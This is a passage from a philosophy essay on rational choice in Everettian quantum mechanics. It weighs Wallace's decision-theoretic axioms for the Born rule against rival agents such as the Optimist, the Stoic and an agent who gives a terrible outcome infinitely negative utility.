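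Anna faced the same conflict over her lottery ticket when she let the number of copies affect how much weight she gave to winning. Death is the case in which that number falls to zero. Here too, the agent wants to stop someone who shares his values and has only learned how an earlier event turned out. If a preference makes an agent pay to stop himself from acting on it, it fails by his own standards, so it is irrational and not just reckless.

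He could avoid the conflict if his successor kept counting the branches he had left behind, as in the median example. But the successor would then have to know how everyone in those branches was doing before deciding whether his own life was worth protecting.

O'Brien replies that Wallace's proof can't settle the matter, because it assumes which outcomes belong in the calculation. He also reports that Wallace doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against the survivor's view. But the conflict over A arises from the agent's own averages and doesn't depend on Wallace's proof.

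Since O'Brien thinks there may be no fact about which view is right, he asks which one people could live with. He imagines a society that learns its power stations have been destroying the world for decades in nearly all branches, instantly and without warning. Its members are terrified at first, but after years of apparent safety most stop worrying. Their reaction is psychologically believable, but the story follows only the survivors, and the dispute is about whether we may disregard those who died.

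### The Optimist

Finkelstein describes an agent, the Optimist, who ignores living successors as well. The Optimist ranks bets by their largest reward, however little weight it has, so he would rather have $2 in one low-weight branch and nothing elsewhere than $1 in every branch.

Finkelstein offers two stories to explain why someone might choose this way. In one, the Optimist is so frail that he would die of disappointment if he got less than the largest reward, so all his surviving successors have it. This is the survivor's reasoning again, and it has the same faults. In the other, the Optimist expects to become exactly one of his successors, as Saunders suggested, and believes he will be lucky and become the richest. But Saunders gave no reason to expect to become the richest. The Optimist knows that he will also have poorer successors who remember being just as confident, so his confidence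 looks like wishful thinking.

He could care only about his richest successor, without needing either story. Finkelstein says this might be callous, but that people don't usually consider callousness irrational.

Caring only about the best-off successor violates several axioms. It violates Independence because the Optimist prefers $1 to nothing, but if we mix each in equal parts with $5, the largest reward is $5 either way and he is indifferent. It also violates the second half of diachronic consistency. Suppose one successor will get $3 whatever happens, and another can choose between $2 and $1. The second successor prefers the $2, but the Optimist doesn't mind which one that successor takes.

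The Optimist's breach is milder than the survivor's because, although he is indifferent to successors whom most of us would care about, he never has a reason to interfere with their choices. The largest reward overall is the largest of the rewards that the successors can reach, so he gets what he wants if each successor aims for the largest reward in his own branch. Wallace's warning about agents who hire minders to control their later selves therefore doesn't apply to him.

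The Optimist will accept a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $2 on tails if he considers it alone, and likewise a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $2 on heads. If he takes both on the same toss, he loses $1 whichever way the coin lands, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Finkelstein points out that the Optimist wouldn't want the two bets together. After he accepts the first, his best possible result is $1. Adding the second would reduce it to −$1, so he turns it down. A bookmaker can't lead him into a certain loss this way as long as he considers all the bets he has already made.

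### Infinitely fine distinctions

The Optimist also violates Continuity. He is indifferent between a certain $1 and a bet that pays $1 with weight ε and nothing otherwise, as long as ε is above 0, but he strictly prefers the certain $1 when ε is 0. An arbitrarily small change in ε can therefore remove a strict preference.

Wallace defends Continuity by arguing that no physical agent can make infinitely fine distinctions. To follow his policy, the Optimist would need to know whether ε was exactly zero or only very close to it, and nobody can prepare or measure a quantum state that precisely.

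Finkelstein first answers that the problem may not matter, because Wallace set out to prove something about rational preferences, not to write a practical guide to choosing bets. Since the Everett interpretation is deterministic, perhaps no agent is free to follow any strategy, and Wallace says that we can discuss rational strategies anyway. If we may discuss strategies that nobody is free to adopt, it isn't obvious why we should exclude those that would need too much precision. Wallace allows that a strategy nobody could follow exactly might still be an idealisation of a possible one, as perfect rationality is. He says that one might relax Continuity for this reason, though he doesn't think that would be justified.

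The Optimist's policy seems to be an idealisation of this sort. Someone could follow the Born rule but give x dollars a utility of x¹⁰⁰. He would prefer $2 with a weight of one in a million to a guaranteed $1, because 2¹⁰⁰ divided by a million is far greater than 1. He would take the guaranteed dollar only if the weight on the $2 fell below about 10⁻³⁰. He satisfies Continuity and every other axiom, yet he is almost as callous as the Optimist. So Continuity doesn't protect the poorer successors. If sacrificing them is wrong, it is a moral fault that the axioms permit.

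Kent's "future self elitist" resembles the Optimist but, as Finkelstein notes, has a way of resolving ties. Suppose an elitist resolves them by comparing the weights on the largest reward, then the weights on the next largest, and so on. He then prefers the $2 for the second successor, so he doesn't violate diachronic consistency. He also satisfies Independence, because mixing the same thing into both bets shrinks the differences between their weights without changing which difference comes first. He still violates Continuity, because he prefers a bet with any positive weight on $2 to a certain $1, but doesn't prefer a bet with zero weight on $2. His preferences are extreme, but I can't find a mistake in them.

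Price suggests a less extreme version of this attitude. An Everettian might buy lottery tickets, accepting a trivial loss for most of her successors so that one of them is sure to win the jackpot. She can still care about the losers, and could refuse the gamble if each of them would lose her home.

### The Stoic

Wallace's remark about precision led Finkelstein to invent the Stoic, who is meant to satisfy all the axioms while ignoring the weights. Like the Optimist, he always expects the largest reward a bet can give. But he also knows he can never establish that a weight is exactly zero, because zero is a single point in the range of values the weight might have. He therefore always acts as if the weight were positive.

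Suppose a bookmaker offers the Stoic a choice between $1 for certain and nothing for certain. The Stoic thinks that even if he turns down the dollar, it will reach his pocket by quantum tunnelling in some branch of tiny weight. He therefore expects at least $1 from either option. By the same reasoning, he expects all the money in the universe from any bet, so he is indifferent between all bets.

An agent who is indifferent between everything can't violate Continuity, since he has no strict preference that a small change could overturn, and he can't disagree with his successors either. Wallace sets this trivial case aside in a parenthetical remark in his proof, and Mandolesi excludes it with an extra axiom requiring at least one strict preference. Finkelstein anticipated such a move and objects that we would be adding the axiom to get the Born rule, not because rationality requires it.

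That objection is fair, but the Stoic is a less serious threat than he appears, because he has no way of choosing between bets and so offers no rival method. Finkelstein insists that he would still rather receive $1 than nothing, and that he fails to choose it only because he expects to receive it anyway. His indifference depends on the Optimist's confidence that he will be the lucky one. If he gave any thought to the successors who won't find a dollar in their pockets, he would have a reason to take the certain $1. His preferences are consistent, but they rest on an unreasonable belief.

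It would be harder to answer him by saying that the tunnelling dollar is too improbable to consider. An ordinary gambler can ignore the chance that a $1 note is a rare one worth a million dollars because that chance is so small, but Finkelstein points out that the same appeal to improbability would be circular in an argument for the Born rule.

### No weight at all on a terrible branch

An agent at the opposite extreme won't allow any successor to suffer a terrible fate, whatever the others would gain. He might refuse out of fairness or because he finds the thought unbearable. Price's minimum was weaker, since it ruled out harm only when the gains were *modest*, but Wallace considers the strict version too.

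Suppose the agent prefers a reward worth 11 to one worth 10. But he prefers a certain 10 to any mixture that gives the 11 weight 1 − w and the terrible outcome p weight w, for every w above zero. This violates Continuity, and no finite utility for p can represent these preferences.

An infinitely negative utility can represent this agent's preferences. Continuity is in the proof mainly to exclude such utilities, and Wallace says that one could extend the Born rule to include them, using the mathematics of non-standard analysis. Ordinary decision theory excludes infinite utilities with similar axioms. So this agent could still maximise expected utility, satisfy Independence and agree with his successors. The same approach works for the elitist who resolves ties by weight, if each larger reward is infinitely better than the one below it. It doesn't work for the Optimist, because he doesn't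 care how much weight the largest reward has, whereas an agent with these utilities always wants it to have more.

The cautious agent can't keep the weight of p at zero. On the Everett interpretation, even staying in bed leads to agony in some low-weight branch, so if he rejects every act that gives p any weight, he has to reject every act. If he gives p an infinitely negative utility instead, he must always choose the act that gives it the least weight. He would have to give up his friends, his work and all his money to reduce that weight from 2 in a trillion to 1.9 in a trillion. Those things could influence his choice only between acts that gave p exactly the same weight, and he could never know that two acts did so.

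This is a better use of Wallace's point about precision than the general argument for Continuity. It shows the agent that his policy would keep him from pursuing anything else he values, though it doesn't prove that he is inconsistent. Most people who say they would accept no risk of some horror still take small risks of it, for example by crossing the road, so they probably mean something weaker. The agent could express that weaker view by giving p a very low but finite utility, as the swimmer did for having no legs, and still go out to see his friends.
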